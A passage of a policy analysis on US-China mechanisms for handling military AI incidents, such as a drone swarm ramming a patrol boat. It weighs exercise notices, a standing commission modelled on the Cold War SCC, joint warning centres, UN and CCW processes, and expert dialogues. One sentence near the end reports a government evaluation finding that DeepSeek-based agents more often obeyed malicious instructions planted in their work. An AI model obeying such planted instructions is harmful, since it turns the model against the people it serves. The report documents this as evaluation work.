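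Reviews can become a way of spying. Shugart warns that a state may deliberately provoke an uncrewed system to see how its programming reacts. A delegation could learn the same thing by asking at what distance the boats would have turned away. The agreement might require each side to explain what its system did in a particular incident, but not what it would do in a hypothetical one.

### Notice of exercises

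One of Kahl's proposals is advance notice of drone swarm exercises. The 1972 agreement already required notice of dangerous activities, and in 2014 the American and Chinese militaries signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. They can add annexes to the memorandum, and one on swarm exercises would fit there.

Negotiators could require notice when, say, twenty or more uncrewed vessels or aircraft will operate together outside a state's own waters. Requiring notice of any "AI-enabled exercise" would work poorly, because almost every exercise will soon involve some AI and a rival cannot see which platforms run it. Shugart doubts that a rival can reliably count small drones, so some exercises would go unannounced and unnoticed, but this matters less than it seems because the rival will not be frightened by an exercise it never notices.

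The notice should give the area and hours, the number and type of platforms, what they will do if they lose contact, and a frequency to call. It should also mention anything that will look alarming, such as boats rushing at a target ship in formation. It can leave out which software the platforms run and what the navy hopes to learn. A first notice could go out five days ahead and, as the Norwegian rocket incident suggests, a shorter one on the morning itself.

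An announced exercise can hide preparations for an attack. In February 2022, Russia said its forces in Belarus were taking part in exercises, days before some of them invaded Ukraine. So a notice should reassure a rival only as long as the boats do what it describes.

### The working group and the unsigned memorandum

Two military forums between the United States and China could carry such an annex. One is the annual maritime consultations, held in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that the two sides reviewed a year under the 2014 rules. The other is the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, which defence officials run. Defense-Aerospace reports that at the group's first session, in October 2020, the two sides agreed on the need for timely communication in a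 crisis and for "post-crisis assessment". The swarm's records would belong in such an assessment.

The working group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. The American account, Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), reports that Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon official responsible for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's international cooperation office discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The Chinese defence ministry's version, in Global Times (2026), refers to avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation". Neither account mentions AI or uncrewed systems.

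This track is supposed to produce a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two militaries agreed to sign one "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of a report in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, says that Beijing is keen but that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much the document should cover. It also cites experts who think the existing forums are suited only to tactical incidents, such as a collision at sea, and not to a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

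No report of a signing had appeared by 3 December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that the two militaries were still working to finalise the text and that progress was slow. There is also no public sign that the memorandum mentions AI. Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026) lists it and the AI incident channel as separate results of the September summit. The draft is secret, so it could still include a clause on AI. Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares* notes that neither government has disclosed the procedures, the obligations, or who would activate the channels.

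The disagreement in Washington over scope is a reason not to attach the annex to the memorandum. A document that must cover Taiwan may take years, while the 2014 rules are already in force and officers already meet to review them. The maritime working group for 2027 would be the obvious place to start, if its agenda is still open. China Military Online reports that the two sides exchanged ideas on topics for it in Shanghai, but Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they agreed on them. Neither lists the topics.

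## Placing the link in a standing commission or joint centre

Naval officers at a review meeting can settle most arguments about distance and speed, but an argument about why software acted as it did needs specialists and may take months. If the swarm's engineers blame a drifting signal and the rival's engineers suspect a hidden order, the two teams need somewhere to examine the evidence. Washington and Moscow set up a commission that met a few times a year to discuss disputed facts, and planned joint centres where officers from both countries would watch the same warning data on the same shift.

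### The Standing Consultative Commission

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, and an interim agreement that limited launchers for those missiles. The two governments created the Standing Consultative Commission instead of providing for a judge. It opened in Geneva in 1973 and had to meet at least twice a year, and either side could call an extra session.

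The commission's mandate covered questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". A government could therefore ask about something odd without accusing anyone of cheating, which would suit a collision of unknown cause. The commission was also responsible for the 1971 agreement on reporting unexplained nuclear incidents, and in 1975 and 1976 it negotiated a protocol to speed up those reports. This is a precedent for having one body both improve the alerts and discuss disputes.

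Much of the public information about the early work of the Standing Consultative Commission comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the later declassified transcript of a secret hearing. Each side had a commissioner, a deputy, an executive secretary and as many advisers as it wanted, from whichever agencies it chose. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner until 1976, had spent fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missiles and space activities. A senior intelligence officer on the American delegation advised on what it could say without exposing sources. Experts from several agencies analysed the intelligence before the president decided which questions the delegation would raise in Geneva.

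The commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish. Graybeal said this let the sides clear up ambiguous events before outsiders concluded that one of them had broken the agreements. The secrecy was imperfect. Before a special session in early 1975, American publications speculated about Soviet violations, and Moscow complained.

One issue at that session was some new silos at Soviet launch sites, which would have violated the interim agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviet side said they were hardened launch-control posts. The United States closed the question in early 1977, after its own intelligence had supported that explanation. The explanation gave American analysts a specific claim to test, though it would hardly have been enough on its own.

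Other questions ended without anyone admitting fault. American officials suspected that a Soviet air-defence radar had tracked ballistic missiles in tests, which could have been a first step towards a forbidden missile defence. Moscow denied it, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. The two governments also worked out agreed statements on grey areas such as what counted as testing "in an ABM mode", according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000). Moscow also objected to the shelters that American crews put over missile silos during building work, so the United States first shrank them by almost half and then, in 1979, stopped using them.

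In the case closest to an accident report, the Soviet Union was due to dismantle 51 old missile launchers in 1976. Before the United States could complain, the Soviet side admitted that it had not finished 41 of them. It predicted that it would complete the work by 1 June, and agreed to an American demand that no more submarines carrying the replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. It finished by that date and kept to the restriction. A navy that has lost control of its boats could likewise admit the problem early, give a date for the repair, and accept a restriction that the rival can observe.

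Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, both praised the commission at the hearing. They had reason to, since they had run its American side and the Senate was then considering a treaty that would have given it more work. The record of cases supports their praise on questions of modest military importance. Disputes in which one side had plainly broken the rules were a harder test because the commission could not punish violations, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

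### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the early 1980s the United States found that the Soviet Union was building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars of this kind only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because one in the interior might help guide a nationwide missile defence. The radar broke the treaty, although Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, judge that it was unsuitable for guiding such a defence and that its builders chose the site for convenience.

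American officials raised the matter in the commission in 1983. The Soviet side replied that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987 three members of Congress visited the site. They largely agreed that the radar could not manage a missile defence, but doubted that it would track objects in space well. Soviet representatives in the commission had to concede that point too. The two sides then agreed on most of the facts but still disagreed about what should happen to the radar.

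Political leaders settled the dispute. Washington told Moscow that it would struggle to conclude START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, and get it through the Senate while the radar issue remained open. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed, in a letter to President George H. W. Bush, to dismantle the radar. Stefanovich (2020), in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, stresses that Moscow also wanted to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty, because an American withdrawal would have cleared the way for Ronald Reagan's plan to defend the whole country against missiles. The engineers in Geneva could not have offered Gorbachev progress on START or continued American membership in the ABM Treaty.

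By the late 1980s the formal meetings had also become a place to state positions. The United States instructed its delegation to the treaty's third five-year review to record the American view of the main disputes but not to negotiate them, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*.

Podvig and Woolf still think the commission helped, because it gave both sides a common understanding of the complaint. They contrast this with the dispute over the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile. American officials first raised their concerns in 2013, but the INF Treaty's commission did not formally discuss them until late 2016, and the United States did not identify the missile until late 2017. Russia could keep saying it did not know what the charge was. The treaty ended in 2019, though by then neither government was keen to defend it.

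A question about AI should therefore reach a commission early and in specific terms. The owner's engineers can investigate "your boat 7 turned towards our vessel at 03:43", but not "your swarm attacked us". Even so, AI disputes will be harder than the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Anyone could see from the radar's position and orientation that it broke the treaty, but nothing visible shows whether a classifier failed or a captain changed its settings.

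When both governments want a settlement, their experts can be inventive. START barred Russia from adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and in 2007 Russia tested what was essentially an existing missile with more warheads and declared it a new type. Washington apparently decided not to contest this. The treaty's commission agreed that Russia would paint a distinctive mark on the launcher and attach a red box to the missile's container, so that inspectors could tell the two missiles apart.

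### Two joint centres, one of which opened

In the late 1990s engineers feared that computers which stored the year as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. If a Russian warning system failed that night, its operators might see missiles that were not there. The American and Russian armed forces therefore set up a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia support joint warning center* (1999) described the plan for officers from both countries to sit side by side from late December to mid-January, with voice lines to command centres in each country.

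Relations were poor after NATO bombed Yugoslavia that spring over Russian objections, and the two defence ministers finalised the agreement only in September, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia, United States Reach Agreement on Missile Early Warning Center*. The centre still opened on time. Russia was firing Scud missiles into Chechnya, so the officers saw real launches, and an American official said that watching them had become routine, the Jamestown Foundation reported.

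Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin meant to follow this with a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The memorandum they agreed in June 2000, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), called for two heads with equal rights, and for joint shifts to staff the centre. Each country would report the launches its satellites and radars detected, in near real time if possible, giving the time, general class of missile, launch area, direction, and expected place and time of impact. The reports would not name the sensor that supplied the data. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) reported a cost of $7 million and a planned opening in June 2001 in a renovated schoolhouse north of Moscow.

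| | Year 2000 centre | Joint Data Exchange Center |
|---|---|---|
| Place | An existing American air base | A building near Moscow that needed conversion |
| Duration | A few weeks | Ten years, with extensions |
| Who pays | The United States | Both, equally |
| Deadline | 31 December 1999 | 365 days after signature, but movable |
| Outcome | Opened on time | Never opened |

The memorandum left taxes, customs duties and liability for damage to be agreed later, and construction could not begin until the governments had settled liability. In a 2001 report, which Fox News (2015) carries under a later date, a Pentagon official said that Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on its equipment and accept liability for the construction. Other American officials feared setting a precedent that could cause trouble elsewhere. The project had also lost momentum while Clinton was leaving office and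 George W. Bush was reviewing policy towards Moscow.

Eight years after the United States and Russia signed the agreement to create a joint data exchange centre, their lawyers were still negotiating liability. A leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), records a day of talks in Moscow. The American lawyer gave examples of what might go wrong, including a drunken visitor destroying the computers and an accident in the car park. The Russian side was ready to waive claims between the two governments, but it wanted American contractors to buy insurance and be subject to Russian law. Its chief negotiator said he could not defend immunity for private firms before parliament.

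A 20 per cent tax on the whole $7 million would have come to $1.4 million, which two nuclear powers could have found if they had badly wanted the centre. The legal dispute was a real obstacle, but it lasted because finishing the centre was never urgent. The 1999 centre had a fixed date, the host paid for it and owned the building, and the staff would leave after a few weeks, so there was little to dispute. Bad relations cannot be the whole explanation, since the 1999 centre opened after a war.

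Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised a more basic objection to the permanent centre in 2001. He said that Russian officers would not rely on data from the United States in a period of tension, and that Washington should instead help Russia repair its own warning system. The National Academies' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021) holds that each country has an interest in the other's warning system being reliable. That is true unless one of them is about to attack, which is what a worried officer would fear. The Year 2000 centre did not test Forden's objection, because its staff never had to persuade anyone that an alarm was false. Designers of a joint centre for AI incidents should have each side bring its own observations to compare, so that neither has to depend on the other's.

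### Investigating without blame

Civil aviation has the most developed practice of joint fact-finding. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft is registered, and where its operator, designer and manufacturer are based, may each send an accredited representative. These representatives can examine the wreckage and other evidence, comment on the draft report, and bring advisers, who are often the manufacturer's engineers. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and courts may deal with blame and compensation separately. The investigators should publish a preliminary report within thirty days and, if possible, a final one within a year.

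The separation from blame matters because people speak more freely when what they say won't be used to convict them. It would have helped after an Indian missile crashed in Pakistan, an accident for which India dismissed three officers.

The convention does not cover military aircraft, and military secrecy can keep evidence from investigators. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Moscow called it a spy flight. Soviet ships found the flight recorders that autumn, but the government hid them for nine years. When the UN's civil aviation agency analysed the tapes in 1993, it concluded that the intrusion was accidental and that the crew had not noticed a navigation error.

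Airlines also have a common interest that rival navies lack. A fault that brings down an airliner in one country may be present in the same model elsewhere, so everybody gains from finding it. A navy wants its rival's boats not to ram its ships by mistake, but it does not otherwise want them to work better. It therefore has reason to find out whether a mistake occurred, but not to share the design of a repair.

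### A commission for AI incidents

Published proposals for such a body between the United States and China give little detail. Fujimoto and Benz report that Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, urged Congress in 2023 to create a commission of AI, military and policy experts and wanted talks with China to begin in earnest. Such a commission could become the American half of a joint one, with the dedicated technical staff that Paul Triolo proposes working for it between meetings.

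Each side would need a commissioner appointed by the national leader, a deputy from the armed forces, engineers who test AI systems, a lawyer and an intelligence officer. The military deputy is essential because Bessent, a treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a vice premier for the economy, lead the current AI dialogue, and neither can order a navy to open a log.

After an incident, the commission would receive the notices, written questions from the other side and the agreed extracts from the sealed records. It could also consider new kinds of system as they appear. The ABM Treaty is a model for this. According to NTI, an agreed statement obliged both sides to discuss limits on future missile defences "based on other physical principles" in the treaty's commission.

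The commission could decide a lot without assigning blame. In the swarm case, each side would bring readings from its own satellite receivers. If both sets of readings drifted between 03:10 and 03:50, the commission could record that as an agreed fact, then ask to see the records of the boats' settings from the evening before. It could close the question, list what remained in dispute, or refer the matter to the leaders with both accounts attached. It could also change the notice form or a minimum distance by agreement, much as the commission for the Moscow centre could have amended its memorandum. Governments and courts would still handle compensation and punishment, as under Annex 13.

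Company engineers should attend as advisers to their own government's delegation. The contractor that trained the classifier has a reason to blame the operator, so a government engineer with access to the same logs should attend alongside its staff. The two governments would have to agree beforehand that nobody can use an engineer's answers in a lawsuit, that engineers can enter and leave the host country freely, and who pays if something goes wrong. For the Moscow centre, contractors were a minor issue in 2000 but the main obstacle by 2008. Meeting in Geneva, as the older commission did, would avoid some of these problems.

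#### Espionage, unequal capability and speed

Graybeal warned against letting the Soviet side use the commission to learn what American intelligence could see, but he knew of no case where protecting sources had stopped the United States from raising a question. With AI, the side that answers a complaint exposes more than the side that makes it, because the evidence about a classifier lies inside the accused navy's own system, whereas the evidence about a silo came from the accuser's satellites. The intelligence officer on each delegation should clear every answer, though this will leave some disputes open.

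If one side's AI is well ahead, its engineers will teach the other side something each time they explain a failure, and the weaker side may suspect that explanations it can't check are false. If one navy has many more uncrewed boats, it will have to answer most of the questions. In the 1970s the complaints were fairly even, with eight from the United States and at least five from the Soviet Union. A government that always had to answer the questions would soon leave an AI commission, so the agenda should include incidents in which crewed ships harassed uncrewed ones.

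The most serious weakness of a standing commission is that it is slow. The silo question took about two years, and Cerniello's *SCC Parties Clear Final Hurdle For ABM-TMD 'Demarcation' Accords* describes nearly four years of later talks on the line between permitted and restricted missile defences. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI may have changed before negotiators finish. A commission can't help a commander who has thirty minutes to decide about his destroyers, except by making him more willing to believe the next notice if earlier ones held up when examined.

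A joint centre could act within those thirty minutes, but it is expensive to staff. Keeping one post occupied for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for leave. The Moscow centre was to have three dozen officers in all, which would have put three or four from each country on duty at a time. For two weeks, two officers can fill a post by working twelve-hour shifts.

A temporary centre on the 1999 pattern would be a sensible first experiment. It could open for a large swarm exercise, in an existing building that the host pays for, with six officers from each side covering three posts. If boats left their area during the exercise, a rival officer in the room would hear about it at once and could telephone his own fleet without waiting for the notice to pass between the governments.

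## Placing the link in multilateral bodies or unofficial expert talks

A commission or joint centre requires both rivals to want one, and lawyers were still arguing about liability for the Moscow centre eight years after the signing. Governments that cannot agree on one can take the subject to a multilateral forum or leave it to experts who hold no government office. A forum brings in more states, and experts can speak more freely, but neither has authority over a navy.

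### Three years of resolutions at the United Nations

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI in general, and asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect states' views. Thirty-one states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). In his report of June 2025, Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision on nuclear use. He also encouraged states to consider regional confidence-building measures suited to AI.

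On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China neither opposed the text nor abstained. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution, but its delegation now objected that the 2025 text could lead to "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

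The same day, the Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. But the United States had affirmed human control over nuclear use with China in Lima a year earlier, and had promised it jointly with Britain and France in 2022. Their votes are therefore poor evidence that they plan to automate a launch. They more likely did not want the Assembly to set rules for their nuclear forces, especially in a text that referred to the eventual total elimination of nuclear weapons.

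Resolution 80/58 led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the ideas ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia rejected anything binding, and participants agreed on little except that further consultations would be useful. On 30 October the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a third resolution with 171 states in favour. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026). The full Assembly usually votes on First Committee texts in December.

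### Autonomous weapons and the November conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

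The definition could determine whether a future agreement covers the twelve boats. Bruun and colleagues describe a long argument in 2025 over the word "lethal", which China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping. Most other states wanted to delete it because the word might exempt systems that only injure people or damage objects. The boats broke two sailors' bones and a patrol boat's steering but killed nobody. The experts considered adding a sentence saying that a system can fall under the definition even if its use doesn't kill, which Israel and the United States initially supported.

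Another term under discussion is "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states accept it, but the United States regards it as guidance rather than an existing legal duty. Someone would still have to work out whether the swarm's context called for a second position source on the operator's screen.

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly to urge negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among nine abstainers, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told the newspaper that China was being deliberately ambiguous, since it says it supports a binding instrument once conditions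 are right.

The CCW's review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until before dawn on 21 November. Brazil and six other states proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, but the proposal failed (WAMC, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). Russia's procedural objections also led to several formal meetings being cancelled. Under the compromise, government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The result in 2028 could therefore be a treaty, a political statement or nothing.

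Even a treaty might not help a duty officer. The experts' 2025 draft had five parts, on the definition, humanitarian law, prohibitions, other measures to ensure compliance, and accountability. The accountability part could include a requirement to report accidents, but the 2025 debate was mainly about definitions and human control.

### REAIM and the Political Declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Support for the summits' texts has fallen since the second summit. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, counts more than 50 endorsements for the 2023 text from The Hague, more than 60 for the 2024 text from Seoul, and 40 for the text from A Coruña, Spain, some weeks after the February 2026 summit. By the middle of the year, the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026)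 had 45 names. Pakistan is on the list, but India, whose missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, is not.

The United States endorsed the first two texts, China endorsed only the first, and neither endorsed the third. One of the third text's 20 principles is to share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. A government could follow that principle by explaining which committee reviews its drones, without reporting a collision involving one of them.

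The US State Department launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024. They promise, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first draft also had a pledge on human control in nuclear decisions, which Washington removed from the final version. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration. It is now unclear how far Washington still supports it, given the Trump administration's votes on similar texts at the UN.

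| Process | Latest result | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions on military AI | Third resolution, through committee in October 2026 | For in 2024, against in 2025, absent from the June 2026 talks | Neither opposed nor abstained in 2025 | Against in 2025, rejects binding measures |
| Autonomous weapons talks (CCW) | Two more years, legal status open | Prefers a non-binding text | Abstained in October 2026 | Opposes binding commitments |
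| REAIM summits | 45 endorsements in 2026 | Endorsed in 2023 and 2024 | Endorsed in 2023 | Never endorsed |
| Political Declaration | 58 endorsements by late 2024 | Wrote it | Has not endorsed | Has not endorsed |

### Whether a forum could carry a report

These processes produce statements of principle, and the rivals disagree even about those. None of them passes facts about an incident from one rival to another. They also meet too rarely to be relied on when an accident happens, since the CCW's experts, for example, met on only ten days in 2025.

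Multilateral agreements can work better when states design them to pass on facts. Under the Vienna Document, a 1990 set of European confidence-building measures whose participants include Russia and the United States, states agree to report and clarify "hazardous incidents of a military nature", and each names a point of contact. That wording would fit a ramming well. But the document depends on governments being willing to answer. In February 2022 Ukraine used a related clause to ask Russia about its troops near the border. Russia did not reply within the required 48 hours and invaded later that month.

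A treaty on nuclear accidents has a better foundation, because neighbouring states can measure fallout and silence about it is pointless. In April 1986 Soviet officials kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident for two days, until radiation detectors in Sweden exposed it. Five months later states adopted a convention that requires prompt notice of accidents whose fallout may cross a border, given to the affected states directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five recognised nuclear powers said they would also report accidents with nuclear weapons, which the convention leaves optional. A similar duty could cover the ramming of a patrol boat, which is just as hard to hide, but a classifier error that nearly caused a collision leaves nothing for a neighbour to detect.

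The most realistic multilateral contribution may be a list of contacts. In May 2024 the UN opened one for serious cyber incidents, which the United States, China and Russia had agreed to in advance. Each government names a diplomatic and a technical contact, and the UN keeps the list without judging anyone's conduct. The structured dialogue on military AI could add a similar list and a model notice form like the swarm's. Washington's complaint about centralised control would hardly apply to a contact list. The list and form would matter most to pairs of states that have no channel of their own, and third states could use the same form to tell everybody nearby to keep clear of the boats. The United States and China could copy the form without waiting for the other 191 UN members.

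### Tracing the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

Unofficial talks are usually for exchanging ideas, though participants have occasionally passed messages between governments. In 1967 two French scientists took Hanoi an American offer on ending the bombing of North Vietnam, with Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, as the go-between. The exchange lasted months and produced no agreement. Experts cannot speak for a navy and rarely know what its logs contain, so a commander with thirty minutes to decide has no reason to wait for them.

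Unofficial expert talks are mainly useful for preparing arrangements that officials may adopt later. The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue on AI has met since 2019, long enough that its ideas could have reached official texts. The obvious candidate is the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima in 2024 about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a subject that such experts discuss.

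The sentence has well-documented American origins, however. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended that the United States affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy committed to keeping a human in the loop, and American diplomats then publicly asked Beijing to do the same. Washington therefore didn't need the dialogue to come up with the idea. The Tsinghua scholars may have contributed more by helping to persuade Beijing, but no public record shows that they did.

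If a phrase from an expert dialogue turns up in an official text, it is weak evidence of the dialogue's influence if it was likely to appear anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that an official text would mention human control 80 per cent of the time without the dialogue and 90 per cent of the time if officials had drawn on it. Someone who initially thought influence was as likely as not should raise that estimate only to about 53 per cent after finding the phrase. If the text instead contained a distinctive idea that had a 1 per cent chance of appearing without the dialogue and a 10 per cent chance with it, the estimate should rise to about 91 per cent. A search for influence should therefore concentrate on unusual proposals.

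The four authors who debated Sisson's model supplied several of those proposals. Kahl proposed notice of swarm exercises, exchange of testing paperwork and shared classification of failures, but none of these has appeared in any published text from the summits of September and November 2026. The incident channel is closer to his proposal on communicating after unintended actions, but it grew out of trade talks, and notifying a rival of accidents is an old idea. The dialogue may have influenced the channel, but the published evidence is equally consistent with no influence.

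Some of the exchange's ideas may also have come from government, since Kahl was a senior Pentagon official before he joined. Officials seldom say where they found a proposal, and a minister in Beijing has good reason not to credit a conversation with Americans. Better evidence of the exchange's influence may come later, if the memorandum on crisis communication or the channel's protocols contain something as specific as notice of swarm exercises. Meanwhile, the participants can give governments draft texts to keep until they want them.

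### Scientists and the ABM Treaty

Advocates of expert talks often cite the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, traced the treaty to a group of American scientists and strategists, many of them at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Around 1960 they theorised that two nuclear powers could be safer if both remained vulnerable to attack. A country that could stop incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Some of the group joined the Kennedy administration, and others took the argument to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, informal meetings of scientists from both blocs.

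At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences could speed up the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues were mostly unconvinced, because defending one's people seemed plainly good. In 1972 the Soviet government signed a treaty based on the Americans' reasoning.

There are rival explanations for the Soviet change of position on missile defence. In June 1967, more than three years after Udaipur, Kosygin still told President Johnson that defensive weapons were the moral kind. On 24 June 1968 the US Senate refused to delay an American missile defence. Three days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that Moscow was ready to discuss limits. The timing suggests that Soviet leaders feared a race against better American technology. Their own system around Moscow was also expensive and worked poorly.

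Fear and cost are enough to explain why Moscow agreed to negotiate, but they explain less well how quickly the two delegations found common ground once talks began in November 1969. Soviet negotiators were already willing to accept that defences could be destabilising, an argument many Soviet specialists had heard for years. The evidence therefore supports the claim that scientists prepared the way for the treaty, but not that they caused it. Adler himself gave politicians a large role, because they chose which experts' ideas to adopt.

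Experts on AI incidents would have an easier case to make than the scientists, who had to persuade the other side of something that sounded absurd. Hardly anyone objects to a navy reporting an accident. But the scientists took eight years from Udaipur to succeed, and the swarm's software would change many times in that period. Experts would therefore do better to work on matters that software updates don't affect, such as the wording of a notice or what a log should record.

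### Sharing locks with a rival

Expert talks could also pass on safety techniques, so that the rival's systems fail less often. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) studied when states share such techniques for nuclear weapons. A main example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a weapon without a code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described American safeguards in a public speech, partly hoping Moscow would copy them. It is unclear how much the speech influenced the locks that Soviet engineers later built.

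China asked the United States for help with nuclear weapon locks in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. After 2001 the Bush administration spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its weapons, according to The New York Times in 2007. The money paid for training, helicopters and detection equipment, but officials decided that the law barred them from sharing the locks.

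Ding's explanation is technical as well as political. A state can describe a simple device to a rival without much contact, as McNaughton did. Advanced locks sit deep inside the warhead, so fitting them takes know-how that is hard to write down, and either side may expose its designs. Such help depends on scientists who already know and trust each other, and on governments that let them keep meeting. American and Russian weapons laboratories built such relations in the 1990s. American and Chinese laboratories had begun to do the same, but a scandal over alleged Chinese espionage ended their exchanges by 1999.

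In military AI, the equivalents of the simple lock are rules that fit on a page. A navy could tell its rival that its boats stop when two position sources disagree, or that a separate device records every command. The rival's engineers could build both safeguards without seeing any code, and the explanation would reveal little. Making a classifier less likely to mistake a patrol boat for an intruder is more like the advanced lock, because engineers would have to discuss its training data, its sensors and the conditions in which it fails.

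Experts should share ways to stop a system before they share ways to improve its judgement, because a lock makes a weapon harder to use, while a better classifier makes the rival's swarm more effective in a war. Locks carry some risk too, since a government that trusts them may feel able to deploy weapons more widely.

### Government testing institutes

Ding's conditions depend on technical people who meet regularly, and government AI testing institutes would be a natural place to find them. The American one is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Britain has the AI Security Institute. China has no single equivalent, but in February 2025 a group of universities, laboratories and state research bodies, including Tsinghua, presented itself as the country's counterpart under the name China AI Safety and Development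 Association.

The American and Chinese bodies have had little contact. China was not among the ten members of the international network that the institutes formed in November 2024. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that agents running on them were far more likely than agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI could test the models because anyone can download them. Beijing can learn something about its companies' products from such a report, but public criticism does little to build the trust that Ding describes.

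By the end of 2025 the two bodies had announced no agreement to work together. Bessent expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models, which could give the bodies a reason to start. However, neither body is known to have a role in the incident channel.

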